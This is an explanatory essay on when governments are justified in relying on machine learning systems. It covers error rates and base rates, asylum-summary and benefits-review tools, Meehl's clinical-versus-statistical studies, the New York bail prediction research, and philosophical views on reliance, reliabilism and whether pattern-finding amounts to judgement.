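# When governments are justified in relying on machine learning systems for decisions

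## What it means for a government to rely on a machine learning system

A machine learning system is software that applies patterns learned from past examples to new cases, rather than following rules written out by programmers. Government agencies use such systems to choose tax returns for audit, estimate the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, summarise case files and answer the phone. An agency relies on a system when its officials act on the output without independently checking that it is right.

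The US federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of artificial intelligence across 56 agencies, more than double the 1,757 listed a year earlier, according to *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* (Sidhu and Merluzzi, 2026). About half of recent federal uses support internal work such as finance, personnel and buildings. The hard questions concern the rest, where an output can affect someone's income, liberty, taxes or right to stay in a country.

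### From past cases to a score

A benefits office that wants to know which claims contain mistakes can start with old claims that its staff have already reviewed. Each claim comes with recorded facts, such as earnings and household size, and a label of "correct" or "incorrect". Learning from labelled examples is called supervised learning. *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, a report by the law professor Cary Coglianese for a US federal advisory body, explains it with photographs labelled "dog" or "cat".

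In one of the simplest versions, the model multiplies each fact by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x's are the facts about a claim and the w's are the weights. The weights start out arbitrary, so the first scores are useless. The fitting procedure compares the scores with the labels, adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats this until further adjustments no longer help. Neural networks stack many layers of such sums and can detect combinations of facts that nobody thought to look for. Coglianese acknowledges that officials then struggle to explain why the model produced a particular score. The scores also don't generally support conclusions about causes. For example, a model may detect that claims with a recent change of address are often wrong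 without containing any information about why.

Developers then test the model on old claims that they didn't use to fit it, because a model can do well on familiar cases by memorising them. If it passes, the office runs it on new claims. Each claim gets a risk score, which estimates how likely the claim is to be incorrect. Someone still has to choose the score above which staff will act, and that means deciding how many needless reviews to accept for each mistake caught, which can't be determined from data.

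People choose the type of model, the data and the label, which is usually a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the thing of interest. Arrests, for example, may stand in for crimes. An "incorrect claim" in the training data is a claim in which a reviewer found a mistake, and claims that nobody reviewed have no label. FedScoop reported that when enforcement staff shrank at the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), fewer audits meant less data for training the models that pick returns to audit. The cases a system is used on can also differ from those in its training data, a problem called distribution shift. A change in the benefit rules can cause it overnight.

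### Counting the errors

Suppose the office runs its model on 1,000 new claims and later finds out the truth about all of them. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Claim is incorrect | Claim is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 40 | 95 (false positives) | 135 |
| Model does not flag it | 10 (false negatives) | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a case the system flags even though the outcome is absent. In this example, 95 people with nothing wrong in their claims face a review. An IRS equivalent is an audit that ends with no change to the tax. A false negative is a case with the outcome that the system fails to flag, and this example has 10.

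The base rate is how common the outcome is in the whole population, in this case 5%. It strongly affects how likely a flag is to be right. The model is right about 895 claims in 1,000, while a rule of never flagging anybody would be right about 950. The model catches 80% of the incorrect claims and clears 90% of the correct ones, but only 40 of its 135 flags, about 30%, are for incorrect claims. In a population where 20% of claims are incorrect, the same model with the same two rates would flag 240 claims per 1,000, and 160 of those, two thirds, would be incorrect.

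Low base rates are common in this line of work. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a written answer to a member's question, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, put benefit fraud at 2.2%. (The department measures fraud as a share of spending, so the share of claims may differ.)

A model is calibrated if about 30% of the claims it scores at 0.3 turn out to be incorrect, and likewise at every other score. An official can then read a score as the probability that a claim is incorrect. Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful, however. If 50 of the 1,000 claims are incorrect, a model that scores every claim at 0.05 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the official choose between them.

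### Language models and agents

A language model is produced by the same kind of fitting, using text as the data. Developers feed it passages, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. The fitting procedure adjusts the model's billions of weights to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The fitted model can continue almost any passage plausibly. Developers then usually train it further, on examples of instructions carried out well and on ratings of its answers, so that it responds to questions and completes tasks. It produces an answer one word or fragment at a time, each depending on everything before it.

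A summary made this way is new text, and it can drop or reword the fact that decides a case. The error table is also harder to apply to summaries, because a summary is rarely just right or wrong, and someone has to decide which omissions count. Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, warns in *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) that summaries may be less accurate for people interviewed through another language, because much of the training text is English-language and Western. The concern is reasonable, but nobody can say how large the effect is without measuring it on real interviews.

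An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through software tools. A surrounding program gives it a goal and a list of permitted tools, such as one for searching a register or sending a message. The model writes a request to use a tool, the program carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next step. This repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. An agent may send a letter containing a mistake before anyone checks it, whereas a careful reader can still catch a mistake in a summary.

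### Informing, selecting, deciding

How much an error matters depends on the role the agency gives the system. The system can inform an official who makes the decision, select which cases officials look at, or make the decision itself.

Asylum casework in Britain is a current example of informing. The Home Office, the interior ministry, uses a language model to summarise interview transcripts that can run past 50 pages. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared caseworkers who had the tool with a smaller group who did not. Those with summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less time on the transcripts per case, and a spot check found decisions of similar quality in both groups. The pilot was small and the caseworkers logged their own cases. More important, specialists read every summary before it reached a caseworker and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or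 incomplete.

Live use has no such filter. All asylum caseworkers have had the tool since April 2026, and Home Office experts checked 0.3% of the summaries between April and July, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026). The group wants the tool suspended, but its findings come from ministers' answers and freedom of information responses. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of 203 summaries the department checked (22%) failed. The Home Office has not published its marking form, so it is hard to tell how serious the failures were. The pilot's reassuring result on decision quality is therefore weak evidence about the tool as caseworkers now use it.

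A government can rely on a model to select cases for staff to examine. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the DWP was testing a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. A month earlier, the department had told Parliament that it does not use machine learning to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. The two statements are compatible, since a review checks whether a claim is accurate and need not lead to an investigation. But being selected is already a burden. The IRS also uses models to select cases, and only some of its AI uses are reported publicly. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, counted 126 active AI uses at the IRS in June 2025, of which 65 were either too sensitive for public reporting or exempt from it as research.

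A system makes a decision itself if its output takes effect without any official considering the case. Agencies seldom describe their own systems this way, and it is hard to find a clear public example of a learned model refusing someone a benefit by itself. But something close to this can happen when there are too many cases for staff to read. Sidhu and Merluzzi report that the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, uses about 250 models and 500 staff to help review 4 to 5 million claims a day. That is 8,000 to 10,000 claims per person, or one roughly every three seconds of a working day, which is too fast for anyone to read them. Staff presumably look at the claims the models flag, and most of the others get no closer scrutiny because they weren't flagged. Deciding claims this way favours the claimant, so it is easier to accept than automatic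 refusal.

A system meant to inform decisions can also end up making them without anyone choosing that. Many agencies promise human review, which requires an official to consider the output before it takes effect. In October 2026 an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026). If the caseworker has no time to open the transcript, the summary does more than inform the decision, whatever the guidance requires.

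### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Reliance is different from trust, though public debate tends to treat them as the same thing. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished them in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). We rely on people when we count on their dependable habits, their fear, or their interest in profit. Trusting them means counting on their good will, and so accepting that they could do harm while expecting that they won't. Baier writes that "we can still rely where we no longer trust", as customers may have to when they keep buying from the local shop after someone has poisoned the food on its shelves. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to set their routines, so they could be disappointed if he slept in, but he would not have let them down.

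On that account, an official can rely on a risk score but cannot trust it, because a score behaves in regular ways but has no good will. People trust or distrust the agency. Baier analyses trust as a three-place relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C, and B usually has some discretion over how to look after it. For example, a claimant trusts the benefits office with the rent money, and the office uses its discretion to rely on a model. Philosophers have written mostly about trust between individuals, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, though some extend the idea to institutions and governments.

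Relying on a system, unlike trusting a person, is clearly compatible with monitoring. Philosophers dispute whether someone who monitors a person closely enough still trusts them, a question that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* raises. An agency can rely on a system by acting on individual scores unchecked and still audit a random sample every month. Without some such audit, it cannot know whether it should keep relying on the system.

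In O'Neill and Bardrick's *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017), the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that "more trust" is a foolish aim because people can trust institutions that do not deserve it, as hundreds of investors trusted the fraudster Bernie Madoff. It is better to aim for people to trust institutions that are trustworthy and mistrust those that are not. A trustworthy institution is honest in its claims, competent at the task in hand, and reliable in both. Publishing documents does not establish this if the people affected cannot understand or assess them. O'Neill was addressing companies and other institutions, but the test also applies to government agencies that use machine learning. An agency that had an accurate model but gave a misleading account of how it used the model would be competent but not honest.

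### What is different about the state

A viewer who wastes an evening on a film recommended by a streaming service can cancel the subscription, but a person on Universal Credit cannot take the claim to a rival department. The agency therefore lacks one incentive to fix a poor model, because it does not risk losing customers as a private firm may. The claimant also cannot seek a second opinion, whereas an applicant rejected by one bank can try another, which may use a different model.

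The state can also coerce people by stopping payments, demanding records, detaining them or deporting them, so its errors often harm people who never agreed to the risk.

Officials also have only the powers that the law gives them, and they often have to justify how they used those powers. Coglianese groups the American legal questions under delegation and accountability, due process and reason-giving, transparency, privacy and equal protection, and concludes that none of these rules out all use of machine learning. The law does, however, impose requirements that film recommendations don't have to meet. For instance, asylum applicants in Britain may correct the record of their interview, but Illingworth points out that they never see the summary that the caseworker reads.

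Monopoly also makes it more harmful for a government to go without these systems, because people waiting on a slow agency can't turn to a faster one. Sidhu and Merluzzi note that eligible Americans forgo more than $140 billion in federal benefits a year, partly because the paperwork is too hard. If an agency refuses every tool until it is flawless, these people keep waiting or go without benefits.

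There are four competing views of when reliance is justified. The first is that a good measured record is enough, however the system works internally. The second, the pattern view, is that these systems deserve little trust because they only find statistical regularities, which is not the same as understanding or judging a case. The third is that a general record is not enough, because each use needs validation for its own purpose and population. The fourth is that the state owes people reasons for what it does to them, however accurate the system is.

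## The view that a good measured record is enough

An agency choosing between a model and its own officials can give both the same cases, wait for the outcomes and compare how often each was right. People who hold that a good measured record is enough say the agency should choose on the basis of this comparison alone. They don't mind that the model only tallies past cases, or that nobody can follow its arithmetic, as long as it makes fewer mistakes than the alternative. An agency that rejects a model still has to decide its cases, usually by relying on the judgement of busy officials whose error rate nobody has measured.

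### Parole in Illinois

Evidence for this view predates computers. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board to find out which facts about prisoners were associated with reoffending after release. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the study. Burgess chose 21 factors, including age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job. Each factor counted 1 if favourable and 0 if not, and a man's score was the total. One of the 68 men who scored 16 or more reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 who scored below 5.

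Burgess then compared the score with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on about 1,000 men who had come before the board. The psychiatrists marked each man as likely to violate parole, unlikely to violate it, or uncertain. Burgess predicted success for anyone with at least ten favourable factors.

| | Right when predicting success | Right when predicting a violation | Men left without a prediction |
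|---|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% | Those marked uncertain |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% | Those marked uncertain |
| Burgess's score | 86% | 51% | None |

The score was one point ahead of the better psychiatrist in one column and level with the better one in the other, and it covered everybody. The study is therefore better evidence that a crude sum can match a professional than that it can beat one. About half the men the score marked as likely violators completed parole.

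Governments still use points scores of this kind. *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*, from the New York City Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice, describes a pretrial tool that scores defendants on a 25-point scale using eight factors with different weights. When state lawmakers changed the bail rules in 2019, the researchers behind the tool had to check whether its predictions still held, and they made slight adjustments.

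### Meehl's question and the studies that followed

The psychologist Paul Meehl generalized this kind of comparison in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether a trained professional or a statistical rule predicts better when given a fixed body of data and a short list of possible outcomes. He had in mind decisions such as whether to parole a prisoner or admit someone to law school.

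Meehl used "clinical judgement" to mean whatever informal process goes on in a specialist's head. A mechanical rule is any step-by-step procedure that a computer could carry out, and an actuarial rule is a mechanical rule based on how often things happened in the past. The difference matters in government because many mechanical rules there, such as an income limit for a tax credit, involve no prediction. Meehl's question concerns only actuarial rules, and the specialist and the rule must receive the same information. A human may still be needed to produce that information, for example by noting a patient's expression.

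Meehl found about a dozen further studies for the book and kept collecting them for decades. The statistical rules were seldom worse than the professionals and often much better. Recht also reports two later meta-analyses, which pool the findings of many studies. In the first, by Grove and colleagues (2000), mechanical methods were ahead by at least about five percentage points in 46% of 136 predictions, and the two were within about five points in 48%. Clinicians were clearly better in fewer than 6%. In the second, Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) compiled 48 predictions. The statistical method did better in 52% of them, the clinician did better in 10%, and the two were comparable in 38%.

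In a large share of the comparisons, neither the formula nor the professionals won by much. A near tie may still be enough for an agency to prefer the formula, because it is cheap to run and always gives the same answer for the same case. In these studies, the professionals rarely had the clear advantage needed to justify their cost.

The general record doesn't show how well any particular product works, however. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* recounts a well-known study by Dressel and Farid, who showed 400 people recruited online short descriptions of real defendants and asked who would reoffend within two years. They were right 62% of the time on average, while COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that American courts use, was right 65% of the time. An agency thinking of buying such a tool would need to know how it compares with the agency's own staff, which a meta-analysis can't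 show.

### Why the formula wins on average

Recht argues, in a few lines of algebra, that Meehl's result is true almost by definition once everyone accepts the terms of the contest.

Suppose there are N people. For person i, the recorded data are xᵢ and the outcome is yᵢ, which is 1 if the person violates parole and 0 if not. A forecaster makes a prediction pᵢ. A function S(p, y), fixed in advance, sets the penalty for predicting p when the outcome turns out to be y. The forecaster's result is the average penalty:

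average penalty = (1/N) Σᵢ S(pᵢ, yᵢ)

Two people with identical data must get the same prediction, because the forecaster has nothing else to go on. That makes it possible to sort everyone into groups with identical data. Call the number of people in a group nₓ, and the share of them who violate parole qₓ. Everyone in the group gets the same prediction p(x), so a share qₓ of them incur the penalty S(p(x), 1) and the rest incur S(p(x), 0). The average becomes:

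average penalty = Σₓ (nₓ/N) [ qₓ S(p(x), 1) + (1 − qₓ) S(p(x), 0) ]

Each bracket concerns a single group, so the best forecaster minimizes each one separately. The only fact about the group in its bracket is qₓ, the number of outcomes divided by the number of people; the bracket includes nothing about their motives or life stories. Whatever penalty the evaluators choose, that rate is the only fact about the group that affects the best prediction.

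A common way to score forecasts is the squared error (p − y)², known as the Brier score, where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event happens in a share q of cases, the average score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. If 20% of a group violate parole, the best single forecast for everyone in it is therefore 0.2.

In an invented example, a parole board knows only whether each of 100 parolees had a job before prison. Of the 60 who had a job, 12 (20%) violate parole. Of the 40 who didn't, 24 (60%) do. A rule that predicts success for the first group and violation for the second is right about 48 people in the first and 24 in the second, or 72 in all.

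Suppose an official follows the rule but makes ten exceptions in each group, based on hunches that are no better than chance. Of the ten people with jobs whom the official expects to fail, about two do, whereas the rule would have made about eight correct predictions. Of the ten people without jobs whom the official expects to succeed, about four do, whereas the rule would have made about six correct predictions. In total, the official predicts about 64 people's outcomes correctly.

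The same thing happens with probabilities. Forecasts of 0.2 and 0.6 have an average Brier penalty of 0.192. A forecaster who sees the difference between the groups but exaggerates it by forecasting 0.1 and 0.8 gets 0.214.

In the example the rates are known after the fact. A real forecaster has to estimate them from earlier cases, which works only if the new cases resemble the old ones. Some groups may also have no earlier cases. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no factors allow 2,097,152 combinations, so most of the 1,000 men could easily have been in groups of one. Adding up the factors reduced the combinations to 22 possible totals, but it meant treating men with the same total as alike. A fitted model involves a similar compromise, with better-chosen weights.

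The algebra therefore proves that the best possible rule is statistical, but the rule an agency has bought may still be bad. Recht notes that a rule can have too few facts to work with, or so many that no consistent pattern emerges, and that missing data plague predictions about people. Rules also become less accurate over time because of distribution shift. Technology companies constantly retrain their models for this reason, but medical risk assessments can stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years.

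### The broken leg

Recht calls the contest a rigged game because judges who agree to score by averages have already chosen the kind of procedure that will win. Recht's term for this is metrical determinism.

Meehl anticipated the objection that a clinician may know a decisive fact that the data don't contain. Suppose an actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg would be right to ignore the table. Professionals often believe they can spot such "broken legs".

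Meehl accepted that officials might spot cases the rule gets wrong, but wanted to count how often they were right when they said they had. In his words, "always the actuary will have the final word". In the parole example, exceptions to the rule have to be right more than half the time to increase the total number of correct predictions. If an official's exceptions are right less often than that, the board would do better to ignore them, however sure the official feels.

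In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they did so, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of them chose their overrides no better than at random, which suggests that few of the exceptions they thought they saw were real.

Doctors reading X-rays provide evidence against this view. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) devised a test for whether an expert has information that a model lacks. They sort cases into groups within which no model of a chosen class predicts the outcome well, meaning that the covariance between any such model's prediction and the outcome is close to zero. If a doctor's opinion still varies with the outcome within a group, the doctor is adding information that the models can't. Using that opinion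 within the group reduces the average squared error by at least four times the square of the covariance between opinion and outcome, apart from a small approximation error. For example, a covariance of 0.1 guarantees a reduction of about 0.04.

On one X-ray task, the doctors did no better than the algorithms on average, yet their judgement could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients. The method identified those patients in advance. This result modifies Meehl's view without rejecting it. People do sometimes notice what he called broken legs, the decisive facts that a formula leaves out, and we can find out who notices them by recording how accurate their judgements are.

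A harder objection is that the average may be the wrong thing to care about. Recht ends by siding with the people affected by decisions, who care more about their own case than about the average, and points out that doctors and trial judges often weigh benefits that nobody scores. In his book, Meehl also quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport's complaint that a group's rate is not an individual's chance. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered claims of this kind by arguing that if every patient really were unique, a doctor's experience of earlier patients would be as useless as the statistician's table.

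An agency with thousands of cases can reasonably care about the average, because it counts the people the agency gets wrong. But the penalty function determines how much each mistake counts. In the parole example, both kinds of mistake carry the same penalty. Suppose the board decides that keeping someone in prison needlessly is three times as bad as releasing someone who then violates parole. Predicting violation now gives a lower average penalty only in groups where more than 75% violate, and neither group reaches that. The best rule therefore releases all 100 people, even though the data and the rates are the same as before. Whether a record is good always depends on the penalties someone chose, and in government that choice is a matter of policy.

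### Justified without being understood

Some people are uneasy about acting on an output that nobody can explain, even when the system has an excellent record. The philosopher Juan Durán has developed a theory, computational reliabilism, under which no explanation is needed. It adapts Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which ties the justification of a belief to the reliability of the process that produced it.

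*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) defends computational reliabilism, on which a person is justified in believing an output if and only if it came from a reliable system, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time. Durán contrasts this theory with the demand for transparency, on which people are justified in believing an output only if someone can show how the system arrived at it. He compares relying on such a system to relying on a microscope. Biologists who use a microscope depend on the optics that went into its design, their own training and colleagues who can challenge what they report.

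Durán has moved away from relying on the record alone. Durán's earlier manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, described the theory in terms of how often a system gets things right. The 2026 version defines reliability as a tendency to be right across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not yet come up. A benefits model tested only in years of low unemployment could have a good record and still fail in a recession.

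Durán's main example is a neural network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used over 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result didn't come from memorising the photographs. Durán holds that they still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection to existing knowledge of either.

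Someone who believes a good measured record is enough could agree with that verdict and blame the measurement. The labels recorded who was wanted or convicted, which is a proxy for who commits crimes, and testing on more photographs from the same collection can't reveal a flaw in how they were collected. This is a good reply, but it concedes a lot, because deciding which measurements to believe requires knowledge of crime, photographs and courts that the accuracy figure doesn't contain.

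Durán calls the evidence that fills this gap reliability indicators and sorts them into three types. Technical performance includes error rates, data handling and tolerance of new conditions. Scientific practice covers whether the system's categories and assumptions fit established knowledge. The third, social type is scrutiny by other experts. Durán's example of this is BenevolentAI, a system that researchers used to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists objected that the drug could expose some patients to further infections, and the team accepted limits on when to rely on the result.

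For a benefits office, the equivalent would be tests on unseen claims, a check that "incorrect" means the same thing in the training data as in the law, and outside critics with enough access to find faults. Durán admits that the theory doesn't specify how much weight to give each indicator or what to do when they conflict. An agency can use it to decide what to look for, but it includes no threshold for deciding whether a system is good enough.

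Medicine is the usual precedent for relying on something without understanding it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and are still not certain why it works. Some treatments with convincing explanations, on the other hand, have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed that they were wrong. Where knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful testing is a better guide than a plausible explanation, and insisting on an explainable but less accurate model means accepting extra mistakes. Some writers have called the preference for explainable models a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022)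 rejects that charge and defends interpretable systems.

The comparison with medicine gives this view only limited support. Regulators approve a drug for a stated condition, after trials that measure what happens to patients who take it. Most risk scores have been tested only for prediction, which is more like showing that a thermometer is accurate than that a treatment works. New laws can also change the patterns a risk score relies on, but they don't change the biology that makes aspirin effective. An agency that defends its model by comparing it to aspirin should be willing to test the model for each use and keep testing it.

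### Judges and an algorithm in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied the standard of results to bail in New York City. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. State law at the time required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court, not guilt or punishment, so the decision came close to meeting Meehl's conditions.

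The data covered 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. The researchers set aside about 203,000 cases for a final check, fitted their model on 80% of the rest and tested it on the remaining 20%. The model was a set of decision trees, each of which sorts defendants with a series of yes-or-no questions. Each new tree gives more weight to the cases that the earlier ones got most wrong. The model used age, the current charge and the criminal record, including earlier missed court dates, but not race.

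Judges had released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court. The researchers call this outcome "crime" for convenience, so the reductions in crime they report for New York are mostly reductions in missed court dates. The judges and the model disagreed most about the riskiest people. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the top 1% for risk, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear in court.

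Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so the data alone don't show that the judges were wrong. The researchers call this the selective labels problem, because judges' past decisions determine which cases have an outcome to learn from. Suppose judges jail every young defendant with a gang tattoo, which the data don't record. The model learns only from young defendants without tattoos, so it underestimates the risk that young defendants pose as a group. If an agency then released people on the model's advice, the results could be worse than the model predicted. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the older studies comparing psychologists with formulas largely ignored this problem, which makes it hard to tell how robust that evidence is.

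Outcomes are missing only for defendants who were jailed. The result of jailing someone whom a judge released is known, since a person in jail can't skip court. "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" also uses the fact that cases go to whichever judge is working that day, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9%, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If those stricter judges were ranking people by risk, their extra detentions should have come from the riskiest defendants whom the lenient judges released. All of them could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did, and the rest came from across the range of risk.

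Those extra detentions cut missed court dates by 9.9%. Starting from the lenient judges' decisions and detaining more people in order of the model's risk score would have achieved the same cut by raising the detention rate 2.8 percentage points instead of 6.6. This comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed people would have done, but it does assume that the lenient judges weren't unusually good at judging factors missing from the data. To check this assumption, the researchers fitted a model to the people whom the lenient judges released and used it to predict outcomes for people released by stricter judges. The predictions were about right, so the assumption looks sound.

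The study's best-known figures come from a bolder simulation, in which the model's ranking decides every case. If the city released the same share of defendants, missed court dates would fall by 24.7%. Alternatively, it could jail about 42% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. Some of the people the model would release had been jailed by judges, so the researchers estimated their missing outcomes from similar defendants whom judges had released. They then tried the assumption least favorable to the model, that everyone the most lenient judges would have jailed would miss court. Under that assumption, missed court dates would fall by about 14%, or jailing by about 19%. These gains are still substantial, though they are only 58% and 44% of the original estimates.

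The researchers also trained a model to predict whom the judges would release. A release rule based on these predictions did better than the judges themselves, even though the model had less information than they did. Whatever made the judges depart from their usual practice, perhaps a defendant's appearance or their own mood, was therefore mostly noise. This matches the result for the official's hunches in the parole example, but with real defendants.

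In later work on the same 758,027 decisions, the economist Ashesh Rambachan makes a more guarded claim. He estimates that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This is firm evidence that some judges err, but it doesn't show that an algorithm would be 20% more accurate or that it would improve on every judge.

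Judges may also care about things the model wasn't fitted to predict. Kleinberg and colleagues found that ranking defendants by their risk of missing court would also have reduced rearrests by 11.1%, and rearrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. They also found that a suitably designed ranking could reduce both jailing and racial disparities. The judges are not a neutral baseline. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, attribute two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City to the disparate impact of release decisions, rather than to differences in risk. But an algorithm fitted to New York data can also discriminate against Black defendants, even if race is left out of the model.

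All these gains come from simulations that assume judges always follow the model, so they don't show what would happen in a courtroom. They also don't carry over to decisions that merely resemble bail. Kleinberg and colleagues say it would be foolish to conclude that a model could improve sentencing just because it predicts reoffending well. A sentence also has to reflect deterrence, retribution and remorse, none of which the data measure.

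## The view that finding patterns is not judgment

A judge who weighs a defendant's remorse has to decide how much an apology should count, given who is making it and what crime they committed. According to the pattern view, machine learning systems do not do this. They find patterns in old cases and apply them to new ones, and on this view governments mistake the results for judgement because they often look the same.

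Most people agree that fitting a model means finding regularities in data. They disagree about what follows, partly because "it only finds patterns" can mean at least four things. Language models may process the form of text but not its meaning. Correlations may not show what would happen if the government acted. A frequency in a group may not be a fact about any person in it. Even a system that calculates well may lack the commitment to the world that judgement needs. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others, and each is an objection to different uses.

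### Form without meaning

The best-known argument about meaning comes from two computational linguists. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot learn what it means. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) Form is whatever anyone can observe, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between expressions and what people use them to get across:

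M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people try to convey or get done by speaking. M contains every pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use e to evoke i. Understanding e means recovering i from it. The listener starts from what the words conventionally mean and adds what they know about the speaker and the situation. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the sitter has to work out that this means putting a hand inside a coat.

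Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and the intents they communicate. Training text contains the expressions but not the intents, so on this argument a model has nothing to learn that relation from. They illustrate the point with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and type messages to each other through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at statistics, and in time it can predict B's replies very well. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

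The octopus can handle small talk. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, but it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often wrote that in response to similar messages. A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus can't help, because a helpful answer would have to connect the words to actual sticks and bears.

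The catapult example matters more to governments than the bear example, because nothing visibly goes wrong in it. A finds the reply meaningful only because A does all the interpreting. Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that readers make sense of any text by imagining a mind behind it, and do this by reflex even when there isn't one. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum discovered this in the 1960s with ELIZA, a simple program that turned people's statements back into questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

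A caseworker who reads a fluent summary of an asylum interview is in the position of A in Bender and Koller's thought experiment. Suppose an applicant says that soldiers "visited" the family, and everyone in the room understands this as a threat. A summary that mentions only a visit by soldiers reads well but omits the threat. If Bender and Koller are right, fluency is no evidence that a summary has kept what the applicant meant. To check, an agency would have to compare summaries with transcripts, and it should be most careful where the meaning depends on things nobody wrote down.

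Bender and Koller's argument can also be tested. They expect the language of such a system to diverge sooner or later from that of someone who can connect words to the world. They put the bear question to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" They also describe an experiment on BERT, another model of that period, which had done surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. Researchers added copies of the questions with one part negated, so that particular words no longer indicated the answer, and BERT's score fell to chance. If a model stayed accurate after researchers removed such clues, that would be evidence against the argument. Current models give sensible answers to questions like the one about the bear, so the failures of 2019 are poor evidence about a system an agency might buy now.

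The theoretical claim also fits current products less well than it fitted GPT-2. Bender and Koller defined a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text. Developers now also train on ratings, which carry at least some information about what people wanted. Whether this is enough for meaning is still disputed. As of 2026, Bender holds that chatbots still only manipulate linguistic form.

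Bender sometimes makes a stronger claim. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she told an audience that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking one a question to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Taken literally, this is wrong, because specialists in the Home Office pilot rejected 9% of the summaries, whereas nearly all summaries picked at random would have been useless. Bender may mean that a model produces right and wrong answers in the same way, by a process that isn't directed at truth. That is a fair description of next-word prediction, but an agency needs to know the error rate, which the description doesn't provide.

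### What Bender objects to

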